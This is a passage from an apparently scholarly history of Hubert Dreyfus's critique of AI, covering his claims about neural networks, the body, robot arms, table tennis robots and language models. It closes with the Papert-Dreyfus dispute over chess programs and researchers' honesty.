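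The idea was not new in 1965. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt had developed perceptrons, simple networks that learned to classify patterns. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote that Rosenblatt wanted either to build such a device or to simulate one on a digital computer. Hubert's 1965 bibliography does not list Rosenblatt. Perceptrons could do very little at the time, but they showed that a digital computer could learn to classify patterns without a programmer writing the rules.

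The claim about method has held up better. Nobody gave these networks rules for getting from shapes to letters or from words to meanings. But Dreyfus also doubted that simple, determinate operations of any kind would be enough, and a network running on a computer consists entirely of such operations, mostly multiplication and addition. He did not separate the idea that thinking follows rules about things like Rooks and triangles from the idea that simple steps of some kind can produce it. The success of networks is evidence that such rules are unnecessary and that simple steps are enough, but it does not settle how people think.

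### Dreyfus on neural networks

When neural networks became popular again in the 1980s, Dreyfus welcomed them as an alternative to symbolic AI. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that networks might show that people can behave intelligently without a theory of the world. In 1992 Dreyfus added that a computer simulating a network does not count as a "physical symbol system", Newell and Simon's term for a device that manipulates symbols by formal rules. This let him treat networks as support for his critique. The position was reasonable, but his target had changed, since in 1965 he had said that the digital computer itself was the obstacle.

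Dreyfus's best evidence in 1992 came from NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. Each training run started from different random connections, and researchers did not find the same higher-order features in each trained network. He concluded that a network could learn a skill without discovering a theory of it. But when Yixuan Li and colleagues (2015) compared networks trained on the same photographs from different starting points, they found that some features appeared reliably in all of them, while others did not.

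But the brothers did not expect networks to succeed. Both works suggest that the approach may be getting its "deserved chance to fail". Their main worry was that a network can fit all its training examples and still generalise to new cases differently from the way people would. Dreyfus tells of an army network that learned to pick out photographs of a forest with tanks hidden in it. It did so by detecting shadows, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one. Nobody has found a record of this experiment, and it may be a legend, but the problem is real. John Zech and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, which helps predict pneumonia if one hospital has more pneumonia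 patients.

Dreyfus was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions instead of from a teacher's answers. He described a backgammon program that reached the level of a good human tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But he thought such programs would struggle to learn which facts are relevant. In his example, a baseball manager sends in a substitute batter who has a lower overall average but hits better in day games. The team's owner objects that the substitute also hits worse against left-handed pitchers. More statistics would not settle the argument, because someone has to judge which ones matter that day. If a program kept separate statistics for every combination of facts, the number of statistics would grow exponentially with the number of facts.

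Dreyfus was right that such a table would be unmanageable, but a network doesn't need one, because it can apply what it has learned in one situation to similar ones. He also pointed out that no programmer could write a rule for how satisfying each action is in everyday life. Researchers have since found a way around this for language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

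Dreyfus concluded that substantial progress towards brain-inspired AI was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because people knew so little about the brain and computer memory was so limited. Within about twenty-five years, AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, and his forecast about networks had proved wrong, much as his forecast about digital computers had.

### Recent extensions of the critique

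Some philosophical critics now apply Dreyfus's arguments to language models. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) credits him with the view that symbolic AI and neural networks both neglect people's awareness of the world they live in. It argues that language models invent facts because they imitate the relations between words without having a world of their own. Dreyfus's criticism of neural networks comes from his later work, since his 1965 paper is about explicit, step-by-step processing. The 2025 paper also tries to explain why models make a certain kind of error, so even if it is right, it does not show that his forecast about what digital computers could do was correct.

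*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that neural networks escape the trap that Dreyfus found in rule-based programs. It points to attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each word influences the others. The network compares two words by multiplying the lists of numbers that stand for them, item by item, and adding the results. The list (2, 1) scores 6 with (3, 0) but 1 with (0, 1), so the word with the list (3, 0) gets more influence. This lets a network "zero in" on relevant words without an endless series of rules about context. But the paper objects that this reduces relevance to a calculation, whereas people find things relevant because they care about them. The objection is about what attention is, so it could still be raised against a computer that did everything on Dreyfus's list of non-formal activities.

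## The role of the body in skilled perception and action

In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus calls the human brain the only existing prototype for the kind of machine that AI needs. He writes in a footnote on page 59 that anyone who could build or simulate a device that worked exactly like a brain could, it seems, simulate intelligent behaviour, but that "even this could be challenged" if someone showed that the body plays a crucial role in making such behaviour possible. He attributes this view to Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception*, suspects that it is implicit in the work of the British brain researcher Donald MacKay, and says that it "will not be defended in this Paper".

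Dreyfus defended his claim about the body two years later in a *Review of Metaphysics* article, "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent", and at greater length in his 1972 book. By then he thought that even "a brain in a bottle" might be unable to deal with new sorts of situations, because people may depend on practical activity to be in a situation at all. Oettinger, who wrote the book's preface, found it curious that the argument left digital computers limited "not so much by being mindless, as by having no body".

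In these works, Dreyfus takes most of his ideas about perception and skill from Merleau-Ponty, and his ideas about needs largely from Samuel Todes, a philosopher who finished a Harvard dissertation on the human body in 1963. Dreyfus thanks Todes in the 1965 paper, so he probably knew the argument about needs well when he left it out.

### Expecting the whole

Dreyfus starts from gestalt perception. He argues that people recognise a thing by forming a partly indeterminate expectation of the whole and then filling in the details. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake at first tastes neither water nor milk and wants to spit it out. If he thinks of milk in time, the taste makes sense and he can tell whether the milk is sour. He thinks of milk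 rather than petrol because he is having a meal and already expects certain kinds of things.

Dreyfus thought that a computer could at best try out a series of hypotheses on fixed data. This method would work quite well for identifying an unexpected mouthful of milk. Suppose that, before tasting a drink, a program gives water a probability of 90 percent, milk 9.9 percent and petrol 0.1 percent. Milk would produce the taste it then detects half the time, but water or petrol would do so only one time in a thousand. Multiplying each initial probability by the matching chance and dividing by the total makes milk about 98 percent probable. Dreyfus would have objected that the program chooses between completely determinate alternatives, whereas a person's expectation is less definite than any list. But a trained network doesn't need a list of alternatives either, as the transformer's handling of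 ambiguous words shows.

In another 1967 paper, Dreyfus asked how a determinate process could give rise to an experience of indeterminacy. Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that by the same reasoning one could reject neurology along with AI, by asking how small neural activity gives rise to an experience of largeness.

Dreyfus's main example in 1972 was speech. Oettinger had reported that machines could recognise between 20 and 100 distinct sound patterns, but that beyond that number the patterns became too crowded to separate. Dreyfus argued that people do better because the meaning they expect affects which sounds they hear. Richard and Roslyn Warren (1970) found an example of this when they played people sentences in which a cough replaced the first sound of a word, leaving only "eel". When the sentence ended with "axle" people heard "wheel", and when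 it ended with "orange" they heard "peel", although the recordings were otherwise identical.

Dreyfus wrote that further progress with speech machines was unlikely. In 2016 Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported a program that got 5.8 percent of the words wrong in a standard set of telephone conversations, compared with 5.9 percent for professional transcribers. The program combines evidence about sounds with estimates of which words are likely to follow one another, so Dreyfus was right that expectation matters. But it has no body, and Dreyfus had used speech to introduce his argument that complex pattern recognition requires one.

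### From expectation to bodily skill

Husserl had described the expectations involved in perception as something the mind brings to experience. Merleau-Ponty attributed them to the body, and Dreyfus follows him. On their view, a listener catches a rhythm because the body is set to respond to the next beat, and nobody can state this readiness as a rule separate from the activity. Similarly, to feel silk, people have to learn to move their hands in a certain way and to expect certain sensations. Until they do, they feel only something confused. Dreyfus considers seeing a skill of the same kind, since it involves focusing, finding the right perspective and picking out details.

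Experiments support much of this. Susan Lederman and Roberta Klatzky (1987) found that people handled objects differently depending on the property they wanted to learn about, rubbing a surface to feel its texture, pressing it to judge its hardness, and lifting the object to judge its weight. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) showed that an animal's own movement can affect how its perception develops. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, when one kitten walked around inside a striped drum and pulled the other in a small carriage, so that both saw much the same things. The walkers later stretched out their paws normally when someone lowered them towards a surface, but the passengers did so only after about two days of moving freely.

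These results show that movement helps people and cats to perceive, but not that a digital machine able to move could not perceive in the same way. Jeremy Fishel and Gerald Loeb (2012) built a robot with an artificial fingertip that slid across surfaces and measured the vibrations. After each movement, its program calculated which textures were still likely and chose the movement that would best distinguish them. It identified 117 textures with 95 percent accuracy. The program used expectations and exploratory movements, roughly as Merleau-Ponty said a person must to feel silk, but its expectations were explicit hypotheses, which Dreyfus thought were inadequate.

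### Carrying a skill from one limb or sense to another

Dreyfus also claimed that a bodily skill is more general than any fixed set of movements. Someone can recognise a rough surface with their hands, their feet or even their eyes, without learning new rules for each. A computer, he wrote, would have to list the features of the object it saw and those of the object it touched, then compare the two lists. A person's body makes this comparison unnecessary. Merleau-Ponty called the body "a ready-made system of equivalents and transpositions from one sense to another".

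Handwriting is a skill that can move between limbs. Michel Rijntjes and colleagues (1999) asked people to sign their names with a finger and with a big toe while scanning their brains. Signing with the toe activated areas connected with hand movements, which suggests that the brain stores something about the signature that it can use with either limb. The finding supports Dreyfus's description of the skill, but a programmer might also try to build a stored pattern that different limbs can use.

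The evidence about the senses supports Merleau-Ponty less well. Held and colleagues (2011) tested five young people in India soon after surgery to treat blindness from birth. Each felt a block and then tried to pick it out by sight from a pair. They were right only 58 percent of the time, little better than guessing, although they scored over 90 percent when they used sight alone or touch alone. Some improved greatly within days or weeks. The participants therefore had to learn the equivalence between sight and touch from experience, and Dreyfus gives no reason why a computer could not do the same.

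A skill can now be transferred between robots with different bodies. In 2023 a group of 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained a single network on them, without writing rules to translate one arm's movements into another's. In tests on robots for which little data existed, the network succeeded about 50 percent more often than the methods that laboratories had developed for those robots.

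The same idea applies to tools. A blind man who examines his cane notices its weight and hardness, but when he walks with it he notices the kerb. Polanyi wrote that we "pour ourselves out" into such tools and treat them as parts of ourselves. Dreyfus concluded that the man can touch an object with the cane without knowing where the cane is in physical space. This describes the man's experience well, but Luke Miller and colleagues (2018) found that people holding a wooden rod could tell where along its length something had struck it, and that the rod vibrated differently depending on where it was struck. The nervous system can therefore use the vibrations to locate the contact even though the person attends only to the object. The same difference between what a person experiences and how the nervous system produces that experience weakened Dreyfus's argument about recognising a pencil.

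In Dreyfus's summary, the body lets us form partly open expectations, use them to give details their meaning, and transfer them between senses and limbs. Only the transfer obviously involves having a body. In 1965 he had described abilities very like the other two, which he called fringe consciousness and ambiguity tolerance, and had explained them without mentioning the body.

### Needs and relevance

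In the last part of the argument, Dreyfus says that bodily needs give people their sense of what is relevant. He had already traced relevance to needs in 1965, when he tried to stop the regress of planning programs, but he did not call those needs bodily until 1972.

Dreyfus starts from a result by Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, that every pair of different objects has the same number of predicates in common. Suppose things differ only in whether they are red and whether they are round, which gives four kinds of thing. If any group of kinds counts as a predicate, there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates, including odd ones such as "either red and round or neither". Any two kinds share exactly four of them, so by this count a red ball is no more similar to a green ball than to a green brick. The two balls seem more alike only to someone who gives some predicates more importance than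 others. Watanabe thought that people do this by means of values, whereas a machine has only objectives.

Dreyfus accepted the conclusion but disliked the word "values", because it suggests another property that a programmer could attach to each object. He thought that people's concerns shape what they notice. He quoted the philosopher Charles Taylor, who extended Dreyfus's example of betting on horses. A bettor reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother died yesterday, and knows that the jockey takes such things badly. He notices the news at once because he wants to pick a winner and is alert to anything that might go wrong. Taylor supposed that a machine would find this fact alongside the election of the jockey's second cousin as dogcatcher, and would have to work out the consequences of both.

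Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that people often discover a need only by satisfying it. In 1972 he credited Todes with this idea and applied it to love. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he did not need before, and he feels that he had needed her all along. His general need has become specific in a way that no one could have predicted from a list of goals.

This is a good account of how people's goals change, but its connection to the body is loose. Dreyfus's examples are love and winning a bet, and he says only that bodily needs give people their sense of a task "directly or indirectly". He never traces the steps from hunger or pain to an interest in chess. A program can also start with a general drive and acquire more specific aims. Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2017) rewarded a program for reaching situations whose outcomes it could not yet predict. It learned to get through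 about 30 percent of the first level of the video game Super Mario Bros. without any reward for progress. It had no body and no list of useful actions, though its programmers had chosen the drive.

### The robot arm at MIT

When Dreyfus was writing his 1967 article, Minsky's group at MIT was connecting a computer to an electronic eye and a mechanical hand that could pick up blocks. Dreyfus used the project to show how hard it is to control a limb by calculation. The programmer has to locate the block, locate the arm in the same space and bring the two together. But points that are close in space can require very different arm positions, and Dreyfus gives the example that we don't scratch our backs by simply extending the position we use to scratch our ears.

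A simple arm shows the difficulty. Suppose its shoulder can turn 170 degrees to either side of straight ahead. The ends of this range are only 20 degrees apart behind the shoulder, but the arm has to swing through 340 degrees to get from one to the other. If the arm also has an elbow, and the upper arm and forearm are each a metre long, the hand can reach a point one metre in front of the shoulder and one metre above it in two ways, either with the upper arm pointing forward and the forearm upright or with the upper arm pointing up and the forearm level. The program has to choose between them, and each extra joint adds to the calculation.

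Dreyfus reported that the machine needed minutes to pick up a block. A more flexible arm would require longer calculations, and to play ping-pong the machine would have to finish them before the ball arrived. He concluded that "the outlook is not very promising".

Papert, who worked on the project, answered in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that the minutes-long delay had no significance. It came from the machine's eye, an instrument called an image dissector. Unlike a television camera, which scans the whole scene, an image dissector can read any chosen point. The researchers chose it because it made programs easy to write and change, and they were still trying out many. It was slow under some conditions, but they knew that slightly different equipment would reduce the time to a fraction of a second. They made the machine ten times faster while Dreyfus's article was in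 press. They cared about how many milliseconds the computer took to analyse a picture once it had one.

Papert also pointed out that the same robot had caught a ball. It could do so because a ball is visually simple, so moving the arm in time was not the problem. He had started the ping-pong story himself as a joke, and it persisted despite many denials.

Dreyfus left the minutes out of his 1972 book but kept the ping-pong. He added a rumour that nobody had yet programmed a six-jointed arm, which Minsky had built by 1965, to move at all. He also described the discontinuities in an arm's movement as an obstacle that programmers had so far been unable to overcome. But in 1968 Donald Pieper at Stanford had published a general method for calculating the joint positions of many six-jointed arms, including those in which the last three joints meet at a wrist. (Dreyfus thanks both Todes and Papert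 in the acknowledgments.)

More fundamentally, Dreyfus argues that people do not make these calculations. He imagines waving his hand at random until he touches something and so satisfies a need. He can then touch it again by following the single principle "Do that again", without any physics or geometry. He writes that people presumably build up their skills in this way.

This is close to a description of reinforcement learning, which a digital computer can carry out. Sergey Levine and colleagues (2016) had up to 14 robot arms try to pick up household objects more than 800,000 times. A network learned from the results which movements were likely to succeed. The researchers did not give it the camera's position relative to the hand, and it used the camera images to correct the hand's path. Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues (2018) developed the approach further and reported that their robots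 picked up unfamiliar objects in 96 percent of attempts. The computer still does arithmetic, but it does not do the geometric calculations that Dreyfus thought a programmer would have to supply.

### Robots that play table tennis

A table tennis ball travelling at 10 metres a second crosses the table in about a quarter of a second. In 1988 Russell Andersson of Bell Laboratories described a robot that could play against people on a smaller table than usual and sometimes beat them. It calculated the ball's path and planned its stroke in time, which answered Dreyfus's doubt about speed roughly twenty years after he raised it.

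Robots took much longer to play the ordinary game well. David D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) mounted an industrial arm on rails and trained its controllers largely in simulation, by trial and error. One network chose among several learned strokes during play. The robot played 29 people and won 13 of the matches. It beat all the beginners and 55 percent of the intermediate players but lost to every advanced player. It could not serve, and it had trouble with very fast balls and heavy backspin. In 2025 Zhi Su and colleagues reported that a humanoid robot had kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person.

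Sony's robot Ace is stronger still. Peter Dürr and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that it had won three of five matches against elite players under official rules. It lost both matches against professionals, but Sony said it had since beaten professionals too.

Papert was right that speed was no barrier in principle. But he was too optimistic in saying that anyone could build a robot that plays ping-pong by miniaturising military technology, and that this would not necessarily be an AI project. Human players vary the ball's spin to deceive their opponents, a difficulty that does not arise in tracking a shell, and the robots that beat good players had to learn their strokes.

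In 1972 Dreyfus went beyond the claim that intelligence requires a body. He held that a digital computer could not have bodily skill even if it were given wheels and manipulators. Ace is under digital control and has a very demanding bodily skill. It gets much of its information from cameras placed around the court, so it does not see the game from where it stands. A follower of Merleau-Ponty could fairly say that a person does not perceive a ball this way. If so, a machine can acquire the skill without perceiving the ball as a person does.

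### Does every intelligence need a body?

Even if Dreyfus is right about people, his conclusion about machines requires a further step, because people may use their bodies to do something that a machine could do in another way. Susser (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Body*, accepts Dreyfus's case but points out this limit. Dreyfus describes intelligence from the point of view of someone with a human body. Dogs, dolphins and octopuses are intelligent too, and he does not explain what their bodies share with ours that makes them intelligent.

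According to Susser, the Dreyfus brothers' later work describes three ways the body guides people's sense of what is relevant. The structure of the brain limits what people can perceive. The shape of the body affects what they encounter first and most often, since they encounter things within reach more than things out of reach. And the body tends towards what Merleau-Ponty called maximum grip, the best available position for dealing with a situation, as when someone steps back from a large painting to see it properly.

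Each of these functions of the body has a counterpart in a trained network. The network's design limits the patterns it can learn, its training data determine which examples it receives and how often, and training improves its responses according to a measure of success. These counterparts may be poor substitutes, but anyone who argues that a body is necessary has to show why they fail, and a description of what the body does for people cannot show this.

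Susser draws a more general notion of a body from the work of the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who studies systems that help to keep themselves going. A candle flame, for example, keeps itself hot enough to burn, melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air. Living things maintain themselves in far more complicated ways, so some conditions are good for them and others bad. This would explain how an octopus can have concerns without a human body. It is a plausible theory of where concerns come from, but someone still has to show that a system without concerns of its own cannot behave intelligently.

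Dreyfus did not claim to have proved that intelligent machines are impossible, and he conceded in a letter to The New York Review of Books that a list of AI's failures does not show this. He asked optimists to explain how a machine could ignore the human context or how that context could be programmed in. This was a reasonable demand at the time, and language models have since met a good part of it by learning from text.

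The order in which AI advanced is also evidence about whether intelligence depends on the body. Simon had predicted that researchers would automate a flexible central nervous system long before a flexible system for sensing, handling and moving. Dreyfus replied that this order would be impossible if the "higher" forms of intelligence derived from the "lower" ones, as he thought they might. AI has since advanced in roughly the order Simon predicted. In 2024, language models could already write fluent prose and explain the rules of table tennis, while DeepMind's robot was still losing to advanced players.

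### Is society more important than the body?

The sociologist Harry Collins agreed with many of Dreyfus's conclusions but thought Dreyfus had put the emphasis in the wrong place. In *Embedded or embodied?*, Collins (1996) argues that Dreyfus wrongly attributes the characteristics of a group to each of its members. A society of people whose knees did not bend might have no word for a chair, but one person with stiff knees who grows up in our society learns what chairs are by talking to people who sit on them. Collins therefore thought that researchers should study whether a machine could become socialised.

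Collins's main example was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was born blind and with cerebral palsy, and at sixty she had never used her hands. She could not read Braille, so other people had read to her all her life. Sacks found her eloquent and very well informed. Collins concluded that someone can become fluent in a society's language with only a minimal body.

Dreyfus answered that Madeleine's body was far from minimal in the ways that mattered. It had an inside and an outside, other people could move it around in the world, and she had physical and emotional feelings. This meant she could empathise with others and imagine the experiences she heard about. According to Susser, Dreyfus's later reply to Collins implies that an artificial human intelligence would need both a human body and a human upbringing.

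The rest of Sacks's story offers some support to both Collins and Dreyfus. Sacks asked the nurses to leave Madeleine's food slightly out of reach, and one day she was hungry enough to reach for a bagel. Within a year she was modelling heads in clay. She had been fluent long before she had any skill with her hands, which supports Collins. But hunger made her reach, which fits Dreyfus's claim that bodily needs show people what matters. The case weakens the argument from skilled movement much more than the argument from needs.

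Collins later tested on himself how far talking with experts can replace practice. He had learned the language of gravitational-wave physicists by spending decades among them, without doing their work. In 2006 he and a physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine experts tried to tell them apart. Seven could not decide, and the other two judged Collins to be the physicist. Still, he had a body and a normal upbringing, so the test shows only that a person can talk like an expert without the skills of that particular practice.

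### Models trained on text and video

Language models are a more extreme case for Collins's argument, because they have no body at all. They have not lived in a society either, but they have learned from an enormous amount of text written by people who have. Collins, however, argued in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) that a computer would have to be fully embedded in human society before it could use language as people do.

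Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of what language models lack because they have no body. They asked models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or how abstract a word's meaning is. Others concerned the senses, such as how far people experience a thing by smell, or actions, such as how far they experience it with their hands or feet. The models' ratings were most like people's on the first kind of scale, less so on the sensory scales and least so on the action scales. Models that had also learned from pictures were closer to people on words connected with sight.

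This fits Dreyfus's view that some human understanding comes from having a body, and it shows where text is a poor substitute. It supports him less on the more important question of whether other abilities also require a body. The models that differed from people about the role of feet in understanding a word could still translate, answer questions and solve mathematical problems.

Video provides a different test, because a model can learn from recorded movement without moving. Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the missing parts of ordinary videos. They then tested it on pairs of clips, one of which showed a physically impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On one standard test, the network's predictions were less accurate for the impossible clip in 98 percent of the pairs. It had learned that objects continue to exist, even though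 it had never handled any.

To act, such a model also needs data on movement. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues (2025) trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms that people had steered. It could then control arms in two laboratories it had no data from, and it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in most of its attempts. Like the kittens in the carriage, it had learned a great deal by watching and needed relatively little experience of movement to make use of it. But it took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, so Dreyfus's objection about ping-pong would still apply to it, though not to Ace.

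## How AI researchers responded

Between 1965 and 1972, AI researchers answered Dreyfus mostly in conversation, in letters and in one long memo that Papert marked "not for distribution". Much of what historians report about those years comes from later interviews with the participants. Pamela McCorduck relied on interviews from the 1970s for *Machines Who Think* (1979), and Daniel Crevier published his history of AI in 1993. The participants remembered a lot of hostility, and documents from the time confirm it. The documents also show that at least one leading computer scientist praised Dreyfus's paper and that some of the best criticism of Dreyfus came from another philosopher.

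### RAND and the press

Dreyfus had attacked Simon once before, in 1961, when he published a half-page objection to a talk by Simon. Armer later said he had not known about it when he brought Dreyfus to RAND. The 1965 paper became a best seller for RAND. Simon resented seeing the RAND name on "that garbage" and accused Dreyfus of playing politics to gain RAND's prestige for his ideas. The accusation had some merit, since few readers take much notice of a disclaimer in a footnote, but RAND had published Simon's work too.

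The paper soon reached people outside the field. In June 1966 *The New Yorker* ran a short item about it, including the story of the ten-year-old who had beaten a chess program. Two years later, Papert complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that popular magazines had "gleefully quoted" the story to show that AI was futile.

AI researchers got their revenge in 1967, when Dreyfus lost a chess game to the program Mac Hack and the SIGART newsletter printed the game. After Dreyfus protested, Simon told him that people bitten by his "sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back, and suggested that he start cooling things down by recovering his sense of humour.

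Newell, Minsky, McCarthy and Feigenbaum seem to have published no detailed reply in these years. Minsky remained confident, and predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Crevier quotes him as saying that critics like Dreyfus "misunderstand, and should be ignored". Feigenbaum was more open to criticism in principle. He told McCorduck that AI needed "a good Dreyfus", someone trained in analytic philosophy who would examine its concepts. He thought Dreyfus himself had misunderstood obsolete work and offered nothing in its place except phenomenology, which Feigenbaum called "cotton candy".

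### Colleagues at MIT

Dreyfus told Crevier that his colleagues in AI at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, remembered it the same way. He openly disagreed with Dreyfus's positions, but he thought his colleagues were behaving unprofessionally and childishly, so he made a point of eating lunch with Dreyfus where they could see it. He said he was the only member of the AI community who did.

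Weizenbaum's account is good evidence because he was on the other side of the argument. But he gave it about twenty-five years later, after he had fallen out with much of the field over his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The break between Dreyfus and the AI researchers was not complete. Papert arranged the chess game, and Dreyfus thanked him in the 1972 book. Dreyfus left MIT for the University of California at Berkeley in 1968.

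Some readers were enthusiastic. Oettinger, president of the Association for Computing Machinery from 1966 to 1968, called Dreyfus's work a "penetrating analysis". Papert quotes the phrase several times in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and in a footnote asks what Oettinger could have had in mind. Oettinger was likely thinking of Dreyfus's account of machine translation, a field he had watched disappoint people for ten years. That account relied heavily on Oettinger's own reports.

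Huston Smith, the MIT colleague who repeated Dreyfus's mistake about checkers, was a scholar of religion. According to Papert, Smith used Dreyfus's paper in his own campaign to get people to recognise fundamental differences between natural and artificial intelligence. Papert says Smith noticed some very gross errors of logic in the paper but still followed Dreyfus on other points. This is understandable, because Smith had no training in computing and Dreyfus was reputed to be an expert. Smith's reliance on the paper also shows why Papert was worried about its influence.

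### Papert's memo

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* is dated January 1968 and is number 154 in a series of memos from MIT's AI researchers. Its subtitle, *A Budget of Fallacies*, probably alludes to *A Budget of Paradoxes*, in which the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan collected the errors of people who believed they had squared the circle. Papert writes that whether a practical method for perfect chess exists is an unsolved mathematical problem, and he groups anyone who thinks general philosophy can settle it with the circle-squarers and the inventors of perpetual motion machines.

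Papert planned three chapters to follow a long preface. "Machines" deals with chess, checkers and the claim that the field had stagnated. "People" deals with the abilities that Dreyfus thought only humans had, and "Liars?" with his accusations of dishonesty. He also listed three appendices, on infinity, chess and brains, as still to come.

Papert says he does not care whether Dreyfus believes machines will play chess. He objects that "so many people praise his papers because they like his conclusions" and do not care about the arguments. He considers the conclusions banal, and writes that his maiden Aunt Agatha believes them too and gives her real reasons, which are that machines do not love or make jokes.

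People had given Papert several reasons not to reply to Dreyfus. Some told him that defending Simon was pointless because other people really had made false claims about AI. Others said that only a pedant would correct technical mistakes in a work meant to show how subtle human intelligence is. Papert replied that he sympathised with people who feared what technology would do to society and its values, but he thought giving up responsible, informed inquiry was more dangerous. He called it cowardice to fill humanities departments with phenomenologists who promised that computers would never encroach on "uniquely human" activities.

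The memo is often funny and rarely polite. Papert follows a heading saying that computers can't play chess with another that reads "Nor Can Dreyfus". He accuses Dreyfus of "intellectual atrocities" and says his comments on programs are as silly as the moves of the worst chess program. He greatly exaggerates in claiming that Dreyfus's facts are "almost always wrong" and that hardly a paragraph of the 1965 paper is free of technical nonsense. Dreyfus made serious technical mistakes, but he was broadly right about how badly the early chess programs played, what GPS had failed to match in the student's protocol and how little machine translation had achieved.

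Papert concedes more than his insults suggest. He says that many people have made silly claims about AI, and that Merleau-Ponty's criticism of crude theories of behaviour might have made some of them hesitate. He recommends Merleau-Ponty to students of robotics. He says he would have liked to write instead about the trouble everyone has in fitting people and machines into one coherent way of thinking.

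### The charges of dishonesty

Papert discussed the personal accusations because he had found that doubts about the honesty of AI researchers lay behind many discussions of the field. Most of Dreyfus's doubts about Simon concerned chess. Dreyfus wrote that Newell, Shaw and Simon "kept silent" while their chess program was losing its games. When they spoke again, Simon announced a program that could play "highly creative" endgames, without reporting the group's difficulties. Dreyfus thought this gave the impression that the prediction of a computer champion had almost come true. He called the story a possible model for studying the production of "intellectual smog".

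The article Dreyfus meant had appeared in the journal *Behavioral Science* in October 1962. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert points out that the article did not announce a computer program. Simon had written rules for finding combinations that force checkmate, which he called a program by analogy, and he tested whether people who followed them would find the right moves in positions from chess books. The positions also came from the middle of the game, so Dreyfus was wrong to call them endgames.

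Dreyfus complained more specifically that Simon had mentioned, but not emphasised, that the rules depended on giving check at every move. This restriction matters because a player in check has few legal replies. If the attacker has three checks to consider at each turn and the defender has two replies to each, there are only (3 × 2)³ = 216 sequences of three moves by each side, compared with some 729 million in an ordinary position. Success with such combinations is therefore weak evidence about the rest of chess. But Papert found that Simon had stated the restriction clearly in four places. Simon also conjectured that similar rules exist for a wider class of positions, and gave his reasons.

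Papert also cited an article dated February 1963, four months after the Simon article that Dreyfus attacked. In it, Newell, Shaw and Simon gave a frank account of the chess programs and rated the play of three, including their own, as "mediocre". Dreyfus knew the article, since he quotes "mediocre" from it three pages after accusing them of silence. He also praises Newell's December 1962 paper for its candour about unsolved problems, some of which concerned the chess program. Dreyfus's own evidence therefore shows that the silence ended within months of Simon's article.

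The accusation that Simon hid his failures therefore does not hold up. About two years passed between the loss to the ten-year-old and Newell's paper, which could easily be an ordinary delay in publication. Dreyfus had much better evidence that researchers had been too optimistic. In 1958, while their chess program was still full of errors, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would let computers simulate creative problem solving. Papert does not discuss this passage. He says that one could more easily accuse Simon of understating the field's achievements and prospects, which is hard to believe because Simon made the four predictions of 1957.

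Papert also claims that Dreyfus could not find a single leading researcher who had oversold the field's progress. But in the 1965 paper, Dreyfus quotes Gelernter's forecast about number theory and Simon's statement that the mystery of "intuition" and "judgment" was beginning to dissolve. He could have used these quotations alone to make a fair case that researchers exaggerated, without accusing anyone of concealment.

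Dreyfus also quoted Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, as an example of the myths about computer chess. Wiener had told a philosophy conference in 1959 that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Dreyfus ended the quotation there. Papert supplies the next sentence, which begins with Wiener's concession that "when they go wrong they will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Wiener was contrasting weak chess programs with strong checkers programs.

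Dreyfus was unfair to Wiener in leaving out that sentence, because the omission makes Wiener sound far more impressed than he was. But the sentence Dreyfus did quote still overrated the programs of 1959, and Papert headed this part of the memo "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". The full passage contains another exaggeration that would have helped Dreyfus. Wiener said that checkers programs already played better than a master up to the endgame, but Samuel's program did not beat the former Connecticut champion until 1962.

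Papert wrote that Dreyfus's evidence against Simon could count as honest only if Dreyfus systematically misunderstood even elementary papers. According to McCorduck, he also dismissed a third of the 1965 paper as gossip and claimed that Dreyfus had deliberately taken every quotation out of context. In his memo, Papert makes a good case about two quotations, one from Wiener and one from Ashby's review praising the geometry proof. Dreyfus cut both in ways that helped his argument, which makes the cuts hard to excuse. But this falls far short of showing that he misused every quotation. Researchers on Papert's side also distorted a quotation when the SIGART newsletter cut Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess so that it read like a prediction.

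### Reviews of the 1972 book

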